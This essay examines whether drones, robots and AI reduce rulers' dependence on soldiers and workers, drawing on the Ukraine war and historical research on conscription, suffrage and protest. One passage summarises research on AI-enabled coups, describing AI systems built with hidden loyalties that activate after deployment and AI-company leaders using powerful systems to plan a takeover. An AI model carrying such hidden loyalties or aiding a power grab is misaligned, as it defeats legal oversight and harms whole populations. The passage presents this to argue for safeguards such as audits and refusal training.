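Small drones now cause most of the casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Drones' share of casualties rose from under 10 per cent to 80 per cent over four years of full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press' *Tanks hide, evacuations take days, and drones cause 80% of casualties* (2026), citing Reuters. Ukraine attributed 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian losses it counted in September 2026, or 71 per cent, to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

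Outsiders cannot verify the Ukrainian figures, and units have a reason to exaggerate because each confirmed hit earns them points they can exchange for equipment, though the defence ministry requires video of every hit. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvia's intelligence service arrived at a similar range of 70 to 80 per cent for both sides. But all these figures measure how far drones have replaced shells and bullets. They are weak evidence of how far drones have replaced soldiers, because people still pilot the drones.

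Ground robots, which run on wheels or tracks, come closer to replacing people. Ukrainian forces used them for 2,900 missions in November 2025, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026). In October 2026 they used them for 31,398, almost eleven times as many, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs, because Russian drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front. A battalion commander quoted in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) gave that 80 per cent figure for a single corps, so it may not hold elsewhere. Robots carry out at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

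Few ground robots fight. Tencore, a Ukrainian company that has delivered more than 4,000 of them, said in July that only "a very small number" had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). But a commander in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade told RBC-Ukraine that drones and ground robots had stormed a Russian position and taken prisoners without any infantry. RBC-Ukraine also describes a robot with a machine gun that held off Russian advances for 45 days. Small Wars Journal cautions that such robots never have enough battery life or ammunition.

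In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines with no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* gives one maker's price for a robot with a machine gun as $50,000. At that price, Ukraine lost at most $1.4 million of equipment. An army can afford many such failures, and Axe thinks a later attempt might get through.

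For now, Ukraine's most successful attacks combine machines with infantry. Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, studied several of the better Ukrainian units for *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025). Drones first map the enemy's defences, lay mines on its supply routes and strike its positions. Armed ground robots and artillery then keep the defenders under cover while armoured vehicles bring up the assault troops, who clear the trenches with grenades. Fresh infantry replace them and dig new positions. Two commanders told Watling that they lose 5 to 10 per cent of their force in such attacks, compared with up to 50 per cent in failed attacks using older methods.

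Infantry are needed for the last steps because FPV drones carry little explosive and fail in bad weather, and soldiers can protect a dugout from them fairly easily. Infantry are also needed to stop other infantry. Russian soldiers creep forward in groups of two to five, under thermal sheets that hide them from heat-sensing cameras, and look for gaps between Ukrainian positions.

In some sectors Ukraine has as few as six infantry soldiers per kilometre of front, where an army would normally have several hundred, according to the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman, whose findings Trench Art summarises. They estimate that Ukraine's combat brigades are short of about 100,000 trained infantry. Kyiv Independent reports that the town of Siversk fell within weeks after experienced brigades had gone too long without replacing their infantry losses and Russian fire had worn down their drone teams.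 In June 2026 a former Ukrainian officer told New Eastern Europe that the lack of infantry was still "the biggest problem".

Russia has a similar need. In a war dominated by drones, its army, one of the world's largest, has so far lost soldiers faster than it can recruit them. The Czech newspaper report *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) quotes a NATO official who put Russia's losses for the year at 455,000 soldiers and its new recruits at 415,000. Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026) reports that Russia has tried to fill the ranks with large payments, regional quotas, pressure on employers and foreign recruits.

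### Whether infantry are becoming obsolete

Noah Smith, whose Quartz article predicted that drones would replace infantry, thinks the war has proved him right. In *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion, 2025), he argues that AI keeps improving while soldiers become more expensive as wages rise and societies place a higher value on life. Today's drones need skilled pilots, who are scarce, and a radio link or long fibre-optic cable, which limits where the pilots can be. Autonomous drones would need neither the pilots nor the connection. Smith expects war to depend more on capital and technical knowledge and less on labour, and societies to reorganise in response, as they did for gunpowder and industrial warfare.

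The war in Ukraine can also be read as evidence that drones have made infantry and mass production more important. Drones have driven tanks from much of the battlefield, but the Hoover Institution notes that drones have been less useful for taking and holding ground. A Ukrainian quoted by CEPA said, "Where there is no Ukrainian infantry, the enemies will be." Cheap drones that last for one flight are valuable only to a side that can build them in enormous numbers.

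Smith is right that machines have replaced most of the infantry in some places. Six soldiers and many drones now defend, though badly, a kilometre that once took hundreds of soldiers. But each of the six matters more than each of the hundreds did, because the whole kilometre may be undefended if they leave. They are in the same position as the technicians who could ground a drone fleet, but they are also in mortal danger and may be stuck in a dugout for months.

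The two readings differ less on mass production than they seem to. Smith writes that the economy that makes more drones may win a static war. People could then regain the leverage they lost as riflemen by working in factories, provided the factories need many workers. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) reports that soldering an FPV drone takes up to 45 minutes. Soldering a million would take up to 750,000 hours, or a year's work for about 420 people. Other workers have to make the motors, batteries and chips, but a country could evidently produce a great many drones without needing many assembly workers.

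### The people behind each drone

Drones still need many people to operate and support them. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* estimates that Ukraine's drone programme involves about 80,000 people, of whom 25,000 to 40,000 are combat pilots. For every pilot, then, there are between one and just over two other people, who prepare explosives, watch for targets, train recruits or repair equipment. One National Guard drone unit, Lazar's Group, has about 1,700 people, according to Military Times' *No tenemos infantería*. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary for RUSI, that large older drones can take 150 to 200 people each.

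Civilians do much of the work in Ukraine's drone war. Matlack and colleagues interviewed pilots, instructors and officials in Kyiv in 2024 and found volunteers building drones in garages, running flight schools and flying reconnaissance missions. An FPV drone usually costs only about $500, partly because many of these people work for free. An army commander guessed that civilians make up 80 per cent of everyone involved in the war. This mass participation is unusually willing, and an unpopular government would struggle to get it.

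Drake thinks armies could use far fewer pilots if one person supervised many drones, setting the goals and approving the attacks while software did the flying. Suppose Ukraine's drone programme has 40,000 pilots and 40,000 other people doing work such as loading and repairs. If each pilot could handle ten drones, the programme would need only 4,000 pilots for the same number of flights, but it would still need 44,000 people in total if the other work stayed the same. To cut the total much further, armies would also have to automate the loading and repairs.

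The software does not yet replace a good pilot either. In 2025, Ukrainian crews told Watling that automatic target lock made FPV drones much less effective, except against things with a regular outline, such as radar antennas. Driving on the ground has gone better. In November 2026, a Ukrainian robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, on a route that soldiers had scanned with a laser beforehand (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The software took over the steering, while the crew spent the journey watching for mines and Russian drones. AI has similarly taken over some of programmers' tasks and left them with others.

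Remote control has changed who is in danger more than how many people an army needs. A ground robot's driver can sit far behind the front because the robot, at 12 kilometres an hour, travels only about 7 metres during a two-second video delay. The same delay would probably make a pilot crash an FPV drone, so FPV pilots have to stay closer, and both armies hunt them. Kofman, quoted in Noahpinion, observed that the balance of Ukrainian casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops.

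### Holding territory

An army can drive out another army and still fail to govern the place it has taken. The United States and its allies won almost every battle in Afghanistan over twenty years, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Guerrillas live among civilians and look like them, so an occupier needs local people to identify them. It also needs local people to run power stations, collect taxes and turn up for work. Most will do so only if they accept the new government, or at least see no better choice.

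On this view, an occupier with robots still needs the consent of the population. A drone can watch a street all day without showing whether a man crossing it is a civilian or a bomb-maker, and killing a civilian gives his relatives a reason to fight. Using more drones to kill more people would not make the survivors more willing to cooperate.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke is less reassuring. In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of lecture slides, he argues that automation would make occupation easier. Guerrillas have usually won by killing soldiers until the occupying country lost patience, and they cannot do that to an army of machines. An occupation like the one in Iraq could last much longer if few of the occupier's soldiers died. Gartzke warns of a second colonial era in which technologically advanced states find it cheaper to take some territories than to trade with them.

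Gartzke thinks robots can win a battle, but the war ends only when the losers accept defeat. If the winner has no soldiers for them to kill, they may attack its civilians instead. He also thinks rulers cannot get knowledge work by force, since a frightened programmer can write bad code without anyone noticing. An occupier who wants a modern economy therefore has to reward people, though this would no longer be true if AI did the programming.

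A ruler who wanted only mines and machines might not need the population. The US Army's 2006 manual on counterinsurgency recommended at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 residents. By that rule, a country of 40 million people would need 800,000, more than almost any state could send abroad, while a mining district with 20,000 residents would need 400. If the ruler expelled those residents and fenced off the mine, he would have no local population to win over.

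The war in Ukraine has produced a "kill zone" about 20 kilometres deep in which almost nothing can move safely. Drones are poor at governing such a strip but very good at keeping people out of it. Human armies have expelled whole populations many times, but a ruler with machines could do it without finding thousands of people willing to take part.

This plan is vulnerable because a mine needs a railway, a power line and a port, and the people driven away from it can buy drones too. A ruler can fence a pit more easily than 500 kilometres of track, and small attacks could keep damaging the track without capturing it. He might decide that a settlement with the neighbours was cheaper than repairs, so they would keep some leverage. That leverage would come from their ability to do damage instead of their work, which would tempt him to drive them further away.

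### When soldiers refuse to fire

When a ruler uses force in his own country, his soldiers and police come from the population they may have to shoot. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German forces stood aside while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

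Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares more than 300 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often. They also drew in more people, so soldiers were more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides, though this may be partly because soldiers have good reason to abandon a government that is already losing.

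Rulers have long known that they can reduce the risk of soldiers refusing orders by replacing those who refuse. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The Chinese government replaced him and brought in other units, which killed at least several hundred people. A government that depends on finding willing units may still run out of them. Machines that obeyed every order would remove that risk.

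*Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in a Georgetown University student journal, predicts that unmanned vehicles will be "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors" and mentions that China has invested in police robots. But there is no well-documented case of a government putting down an uprising with autonomous machines. The experience of Ukraine's army does not transfer easily to police work, because drones there mostly destroy what they find, while police have to search flats, separate suspects from bystanders and take people away alive. Robots are still bad at ordinary physical tasks.

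A ruler who needed his people to work would therefore get little use out of such machines, since bombing workers would not get them back to work. If he no longer needed workers, he might be satisfied with machines that could only watch and kill. Automating production would then make crude robots more useful for repression, even if the robots had not improved.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Soldiers who refuse orders limit coup plotters as well as rulers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special forces they relied on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group would no longer need many people to cooperate.

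They describe several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helps build military AI could give it a loyalty that stays hidden until the machines are in service. Or the leaders of an AI company or a government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan the takeover, find weaknesses in other people's defences and design weapons.

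Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on what future systems might be able to do. But the coup would not require machines to replace most workers. Dockers and nurses could still be indispensable when a dozen people took control of the army. They could strike afterwards, but they would face forces that had no sympathy with them. Political inclusion could therefore end well before mass participation did.

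Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that mostly restore the need for other people's consent. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, independent auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most capable ones. A court or parliament with its own advanced AI would be harder to surprise.

### Surveillance before the protest

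Governments already use AI to stop crowds from forming, so that they don't have to ask anyone to shoot. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of protests. Local governments bought more after unrest. Where they had bought more, conditions that usually bring out protesters, such as good weather, led to less unrest than elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software, including products for commercial customers.

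This is better evidence than predictions about robot police, because it concerns systems in use. It suggests that surveillance can work despite the gaps and false alarms that other researchers have found. But facial recognition complements police officers rather than replacing them, because officers still have to visit the people it identifies. China continues to employ a very large police force.

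Surveillance can nevertheless reduce the number of officers a ruler needs. Suppose 10,000 people are thinking of joining a protest and 100 of them are organising it. Police who cannot identify the organisers may have to face all 10,000 in the street. If cameras and phone records identify most of the organisers, a few dozen officers can detain them at home over several nights. The officers are also less likely to refuse, because they face one frightened person at a time rather than a crowd that may include their relatives.

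In Gartzke's account, a government shares when force would cost more than sharing, as in the earlier calculation about elites. For most of modern history force has grown more expensive, because wages rose and skilled people were hard to coerce. Surveillance and robotic police would make it cheaper. Gartzke does not test this theory, but Beraja and colleagues' results fit the part about surveillance.

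### How few people would be enough

Even a heavily automated force would depend on several groups of people. Their leverage depends partly on how soon anyone would notice if they stopped work.

| Who is still needed | What happens if they stop | How soon it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and operators | Machines receive no new orders | Immediately |
| Technicians | Batteries run down and faults accumulate | Days or weeks |
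| Programmers | Opponents learn to jam or deceive the machines | Weeks in a war, longer against an unarmed crowd |
| Factory workers | Nobody replaces destroyed machines | When stocks run out |
| Makers of chips and other parts | Factories stop | Months, and many of these people are abroad |

The last three groups matter much more in a war than in domestic repression. In Ukraine, drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to twelve weeks, according to research Drake cites in RUSI, because the Russians keep finding ways to defeat them. Both sides also lose drones constantly. Unarmed protesters destroy few machines and cannot easily jam them, so a government could police its own people for a long time with the robots it already had. It could stop relying on mass participation at home years before it could do so in a war against an equal. A ruler with dangerous neighbours would still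 need the support of a large part of the population.

Needing fewer people also lets a ruler be more selective. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and one in 500 of them, or 100,000 people, would fire on a crowd whenever he asked. If he needs 500,000 soldiers and police, four-fifths of them must come from people who might refuse. If machines cut the number to 20,000, he could fill every post from the 100,000 who would obey. Refusals would then no longer limit him, even though the average citizen is no more obedient than before.

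In practice he would have trouble telling who was really loyal, and a single disloyal engineer could do far more harm than a disloyal rifleman. If each of the 20,000 had a one in 10,000 chance of turning against him each year, he should expect two traitors a year.

A ruler could protect himself by requiring two people to approve every important command, as the United States does with its nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted to turn the machines on him would then need an accomplice. But the rule would also mean that two people, rather than one, could block an order to fire on a crowd if they thought it was wrong.

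## Whether mass armies and mass labour brought political inclusion

A ruler who can govern with 20,000 obedient soldiers no longer has to worry whether anyone else would obey him. How much everyone else loses depends on what they had gained from being needed. The threshold claim assumes they had gained a great deal, including the vote. Researchers have tested this assumption against records of armies, elections and protests, and their results support a weaker version. Being needed helped people in some cases, mostly during wars or where workers were organised, and brought them nothing in others.

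### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Onorato and colleagues, who tied the rise of the mass army to the railway and its decline to precise missiles, also estimated the size of both changes. They used 443 country-years of war and compared each great power with itself at other dates. After 1859, the average wartime army was about 2 million soldiers larger than before, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, that share fell by 2.0 points, which reversed almost all of the rise. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with 32,000 to 44,000 more soldiers, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

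Britain is a useful test of how railways affected the size of armed forces, because railways can supply an army but not a fleet. Between 1813 and 1917 the British navy grew to about two and a half times its former size, while the army grew thirteenfold.

The same data support their argument that railways led to universal conscription. An extra 10,000 kilometres of track was associated with a 9 to 11 percentage point higher chance of universal conscription, but railways were not associated with conscription in general, which usually let the better-off buy their way out.

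The evidence linking missiles to smaller armies is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link disappears when Onorato and colleagues leave out the two world wars.

These results support the threshold claim on one point, that technology helps determine how many soldiers a state needs. But that need fell about half a century ago, long before AI could fly a drone, so the claim must rest mainly on the leverage of workers and taxpayers.

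Governments may also have found it easier to raise large armies because their citizens could already vote. In the same data, democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states.

Historians disagree about when the mass army began. Eloranta and Hoffman write in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, their review of the economic history of war, that the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon changed the nature of warfare. The change looks smaller in the data collected by Onorato and colleagues. France had about 732,000 men under arms in 1794, twice its previous peak but only 2.7 per cent of its population. By 1918 its army was more than six times the size of Napoleon's in 1812. The earlier date is hard to reconcile with the threshold claim, because most European men did not get an equal vote until a century or more later.

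### Why a conscript might get the vote

A government can conscript soldiers more easily than it can make them fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) model this problem mathematically in *War and Endogenous Democracy*. In their model, a rich elite governs a country that may have to fight a war. The poor make up the army, and the country wins only if enough of them fight hard, which is dangerous for them. If it loses, the enemy takes part of everyone's income permanently. The elite can offer the soldiers nothing, promise them money or promise them the vote.

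Soldiers will not fight for a promise they expect the elite to break. Like Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolt, the model depends on a danger that comes and goes, but here the danger is foreign war. Another war is fairly likely soon after the last one and becomes less likely as peace lasts. If the elite breaks its word, the soldiers will never fight hard for it again. The elite fears this punishment when war is close but hardly cares about it during a long peace, so it would stop paying then. The vote solves this problem because the elite grants it soon after the war, while it still fears the next one, and afterwards the voters set the taxes themselves.

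The result depends on how bad a defeat would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that paying the soldiers costs the elite 10 per decade. Granting them the vote costs it 30 in total, which is more than the payments would add up to if the elite gives less weight to distant decades. The chance of another war is 40 per cent in the first decade of peace and 5 per cent in each later decade, and soldiers who get neither payment nor the vote will lose that war.

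| Elite's loss from a defeat | Expected loss from refusing, first decade | Expected loss from refusing, later decades | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1 | Concedes nothing |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | Grants the vote |
| 400 | 160 | 20 | Pays the soldiers and keeps power |

If a defeat would cost the elite 100, stopping the payments in a quiet decade would save it 10 and add an expected loss of only 5. The soldiers can work this out, so only the vote will satisfy them. If a defeat would cost 400, the expected loss rises to 20, so the soldiers can believe the elite's promise of money and it never has to share power. Ticchi and Vindigni conclude that a moderate foreign threat is the most likely to bring democracy, and that elites in more unequal countries are less likely to concede anything.

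Prussia is used as the example of a country under extreme threat. It had no natural borders, and Napoleon crushed its army in 1806. Its rulers abolished serfdom the next year and introduced general conscription in 1814. Later, under Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but real power lay with Prussia, whose elections gave far more weight to the rich. The Kaiser promised to reform those elections in 1917, when he needed his soldiers most. Britain, protected by the sea, is the example of a country under moderate threat. Its electorate grew from 8 million to 21 million in 1918.

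The model fits both histories, but nobody measured the two threats beforehand and then predicted the outcomes. It also covers only the last part of Britain's extension of the vote. Parliament had already extended it in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when Britain had no conscript army, and Ticchi and Vindigni attribute those reforms to fear of revolution and to conflict within the elite.

Their assumption that the vote is permanent does not always hold either. About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War, and an 1870 constitutional amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. From 1890 southern states used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote away, and most Black southerners could not vote until 1965.

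The model begins with an elite that needs its citizens to fight hard. If machines did the fighting, the elite would no longer have that need, so it would have no military reason to offer citizens money or votes, however dangerous the enemy.

### What happened to voting rights in wartime

Ingesson and colleagues looked for such bargains in countries around the world from 1817 to 2000. They left out countries where all men could already vote, which left 1,371 country-years. Governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times in that sample, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The researchers estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, allowing for income, growth, urbanisation, land inequality and dependence on oil and minerals.

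| | In peacetime | In wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the rate for wartime conscription differs significantly from the others. At these rates, a country that fought a four-year war with conscripts would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote, compared with 6 per cent for a country that fought one without conscripts.

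Conscription, which applied almost entirely to men, had no such link with reforms that gave the vote to women alone. Ingesson and colleagues see this as a sign that governments gave the vote in return for service. If war had simply made governments more generous, women should have benefited as well. Women did sometimes gain when a government extended the vote more widely. Canada gave it to everyone in its armed forces in 1917, including nurses, and Britain gave it to many women over 30 in 1918, mainly because of their work for the war effort.

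In the same data, Ingesson and colleagues examined 6,317 country-years under authoritarian governments and found that countries with conscription were no more likely than others to become democracies, even just after a war, when the threat from armed veterans should have been greatest. They conclude that a bargain explains the pattern better than a threat does. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whose records of voting reforms they used, had instead concluded that the threat of revolution was the main cause of those reforms.

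The bargain was also limited, because men could gain the vote and still have no way to remove the government, as in Germany in 1871. Among the countries for which Ingesson and colleagues had data on both the extension of the vote and the transition to democracy, only three did both in the same year.

Conscription did not protect democracies from their own armies. Argentina had it for most of the twentieth century, and its officers still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts took part in Chile's 1973 coup. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts may not oppose a coup, and that those who do will struggle to coordinate a refusal. Professional officers matter more. This weakens the argument that replacing human soldiers with machines would remove a dependable safeguard, though refusals can stop a coup, as those of the special forces in Moscow did in 1991.

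The estimate of 11.9 per cent rests on few events, because only some of the 47 extensions happened in wartime, and an unmeasured cause could explain it. Countries that stayed neutral in the First World War also extended the vote, which is another reason for caution. Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage to 1915 in Denmark and Norway, 1918 in Sweden and 1919 in the Netherlands. Sweden's conservatives gave way just after revolution broke out in Germany, which fits the theory that elites feared revolt. Denmark's reform came two years before the Russian Revolution, and neither fear of revolt nor the need to fight a war explains it well.

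### War and the welfare state

Political inclusion also covers public spending, where the effect of war lasted longer. LSE's *The legacy of World War II on social spending in the Western world* (2018) describes a comparison of 18 countries, in which researchers combined three indicators of fighting and occupation into an index of how hard the war had hit each country. The index helped explain differences in social spending until the late 1960s, more than twenty years after the war.

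Welfare spending after a war may have rewarded people for their service, but it may also have met needs the war created. The political scientist Obinger summarises research in which the intensity of a war drove welfare reform, while being at war was not enough by itself. Intensity includes how long a country fought, whether there was combat on its territory and how many victims it had. Wars leave widows, orphans, disabled veterans and families without homes, and governments spent heavily to support them. A country could therefore end up with a large welfare state because of war damage, regardless of how much leverage its soldiers had. This makes spending after an intense war weaker evidence for the threshold claim than votes granted to conscripts.

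A more direct link is the health of recruits. In 1828 a Prussian general complained to his king that child labour in the Rhineland's textile mills was leaving the army short of fit men, and in 1839 Prussia banned children under nine from factory work. Around 1900 Britain found that a large share of the volunteers from its industrial cities were unfit to serve, and politicians began to worry about what schoolchildren ate. In Japan, 40 per cent of young men failed the army's medical examination in 1935. Within a few years the government had set up a welfare ministry and passed a national health insurance law.

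None of these governments had to give anyone the vote to get healthier soldiers. Japan became less democratic as it expanded its health insurance, and Nazi Germany paid generous allowances to soldiers' families during the war. This part of the welfare state is the most exposed to automation, because a government with an army of machines has no military reason to care whether children are well fed. Voters may still care, which is one reason it matters whether people who receive benefits also have power.

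### Workers against dictators

Workers had more lasting success than soldiers in bringing about democracy itself. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) uses data on who took part in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. It compares movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes with other movements, and with countries that had no organised mass opposition. Movements dominated by either group brought democracy more often. The result for industrial workers held up well after accounting for other explanations, but the evidence for the middle classes was mixed. The link was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades.

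*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' own summary, gives two reasons. Industrial workers often wanted democracy, and they had unions, social democratic parties and foreign allies to help them get it. Movements made up almost entirely of peasants rarely led to democratic reform, which fits the idea that even indispensable people have no leverage until they organise.

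These findings do not isolate the effect of workers' power to stop work. A union also supplies leaders, money, meeting places and a habit of acting together, and a movement could use these without calling a strike. Workers may also be more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win. If organisation mattered more than the threat to production, a movement of people without jobs might succeed too, provided they could build something like a union.

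Poland shows both the power of workers and its limits. Solidarity, the trade union that grew out of the 1980 shipyard strikes, soon had about 10 million members in a country of 36 million. No Polish government could replace so many workers. Yet the army imposed martial law in December 1981, arrested the union's leaders and kept the Communists in power for most of the decade. The government eventually negotiated, partly because the economy was failing and new strikes had broken out in 1988, and partly because Mikhail Gorbachev was no longer willing to send Soviet troops to rescue it. The workers kept their leverage through eight years of repression, but it brought them elections only after Soviet policy changed.

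Tunisia shows that a strong labour movement cannot always defend what it has won. Dahlum and colleagues contrast its 2011 revolution, in which organised labour joined a broad coalition, with Egypt's, which drew mainly on urban professionals and ended in a new autocracy. In 2021, after they published this comparison, Tunisia's president suspended parliament. He has since dismantled much of the country's democracy, even though its main trade union still exists and the union members' work is as necessary as it was in 2011.

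Several protest movements of recent decades have ended in repression or short-lived democracies, and some researchers argue that mass protest no longer works as well as it did. Dahl (2026) objects in *Only a moment in time* that such claims rest largely on descriptive patterns and do not properly account for chance or other causes. If protest has become less effective, machines can't be the main reason, because dictators still depend on human workers and mostly on human police.

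### War and cooperation over thousands of years

Votes and welfare states are recent, but people have lived in states for about five thousand years. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues in *Ultrasociety* (2016) that war made cooperation on the scale of states possible. Inside a society, selfish people tend to do better than those who pay their taxes and stand firm in battle, because they are protected without contributing. But a society with many cooperators tends to defeat a society with few, and the winner absorbs the loser or imposes its own institutions.

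An example with invented numbers shows how the two pressures combine. In one society 80 per cent of people cooperate, and in its equally large neighbour 20 per cent do, for an average of 50. Selfish people do better within each society, so over a generation the shares fall to 75 and 15 per cent, and the average to 45. If the first society then conquers the second and its customs replace the loser's, the average rises to 75. Cooperation can therefore spread even while it is declining inside every society, as long as wars are frequent and decisive enough.

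Turchin and three colleagues tested this idea in 2013 with a computer simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. In the simulation, military technology based on horses spread outwards from the steppe and made war more intense wherever it arrived. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, the simulation accounted for only 16 per cent.

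A later test used Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record the features of past societies. In 2022 Turchin and his colleagues compared 17 possible causes of large, complex societies, including religion, trade, class conflict and public works such as irrigation. Productive farming combined with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry, best fitted the data.

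*Nature* published a study of religion based on Seshat in 2019, and the researchers retracted it in 2021 after critics showed that its conclusion depended on how they had treated missing data. Missing data is less of a problem for cavalry and iron, which leave physical traces, than for beliefs about gods. But a statistical pattern over thousands of years cannot rule out that large states were simply better able to afford horses and iron.

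Turchin argues that war favoured societies that could get strangers to work together, even by force. In his account, most foragers lived as rough equals, while the first large states had god-kings, slaves and sometimes human sacrifice. A strict chain of command helped these states win battles, so war spread despotism. Later, war partly curbed the worst despotism. Extremely oppressed people fought badly and rebelled often, so states whose religions or laws set some limits on the ruler tended to last longer. The theory therefore explains oppression as well as welfare, and does not predict that a society that needs its people will let them vote.

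Turchin's theory suggests a broader danger than the loss of the vote. If machines decided wars, the society with the best machines would win, and a society whose people trusted and helped each other would have no special advantage. The old pressure against selfishness and extreme oppression would weaken. But the process Turchin describes took centuries, and customs that war helped create might survive for a long time without it.

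### Guns and armies without rights

European infantry had firearms by the sixteenth century, but hardly any ordinary Europeans could vote before the nineteenth. This delay is a problem for any theory that ordinary people gain power from weapons they can use, including Smith's view that the gun itself gave them power. It counts less against the claim that large numbers mattered, because guns did not greatly increase the number of people the great powers needed. In Onorato and colleagues' figures, these states mobilised on average 1.8 per cent of their population for war in the seventeenth century and 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth, about the same as in the nineteenth.

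Russia is a harder case because the state needed its peasant soldiers for two centuries and gave them almost nothing for most of that time. Peter the Great began regular conscription of peasants in 1705, at first for life. These men beat Sweden and later Napoleon, but most Russian peasants remained serfs or bound to state land until the 1860s. The state freed the serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and introduced universal military service in 1874. Russia held no national elections until 1906.

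In the twentieth century, dictators had armies as large as any democracy's. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet armed forces during the Second World War, and about 27 million Soviet soldiers and civilians died. Stalin depended on his people to win the war, but his secret police had informers throughout the army, and a soldier who talked about demanding elections risked his life. After the victory, Stalin kept the one-party state and sent many returning Soviet prisoners of war to labour camps or labour battalions. North Korea has one of the highest military participation ratios in the world today, and it gives its conscripts no political rights.

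War can also strengthen dictators. Zwittlinger, in *Democracy in the Trenches*, links involvement in war to tougher autocracies and weaker democracies. Some scholars argue that people support democratic values only once they feel safe. A population that fears invasion may rally behind a strong leader, so the same war could give soldiers more leverage but make them less inclined to use it.

People have also won the vote without mass service. India's 1950 constitution gave the vote to all adults, although the country had never had conscription and most of its people were poor farmers. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893, two decades before the First World War drew women elsewhere into munitions factories.

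Mass participation was therefore neither necessary for political inclusion nor enough to produce it, but it could still have made inclusion more likely. Ingesson and colleagues' figures on war and Dahlum and colleagues' figures on industrial workers are both consistent with this. If the need for mass participation only made inclusion more likely, the end of that need would make inclusion less likely but would not rule it out.

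### Ideas, rivals and mistakes

Kurzman and Leahey (2011), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, look beyond armies and strikes for the causes of democracy and point to educated people who believed in it. Their historical evidence suggests that a growing class of intellectuals mattered in the democratic revolutions of the decade before the First World War. They also found that between 1989 and 1996, countries in which more adults had higher education moved further towards democracy on two different scales. Indicators for the working class and the middle class had significant effects too, so education supplements the explanation based on workers.

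Governments need engineers and administrators, so graduates can have leverage as well as ideals. If this route to democracy depended on their skills, AI would threaten it along with the others. The route could survive automation if it depended on their beliefs, although educated people have supported dictatorships too.

Rivalry within an elite can also lead it to extend the vote. In Britain in 1867, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals and ended up passing a reform that roughly doubled the electorate. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that politicians can win a small electorate by handing out favours, whereas a large one pushes them towards services that benefit everyone. Members of the elite who received few favours could therefore gain from a wider vote. In nineteenth-century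 cities they had good reason to want clean water and sewers, because cholera could spread from a slum to their own street.

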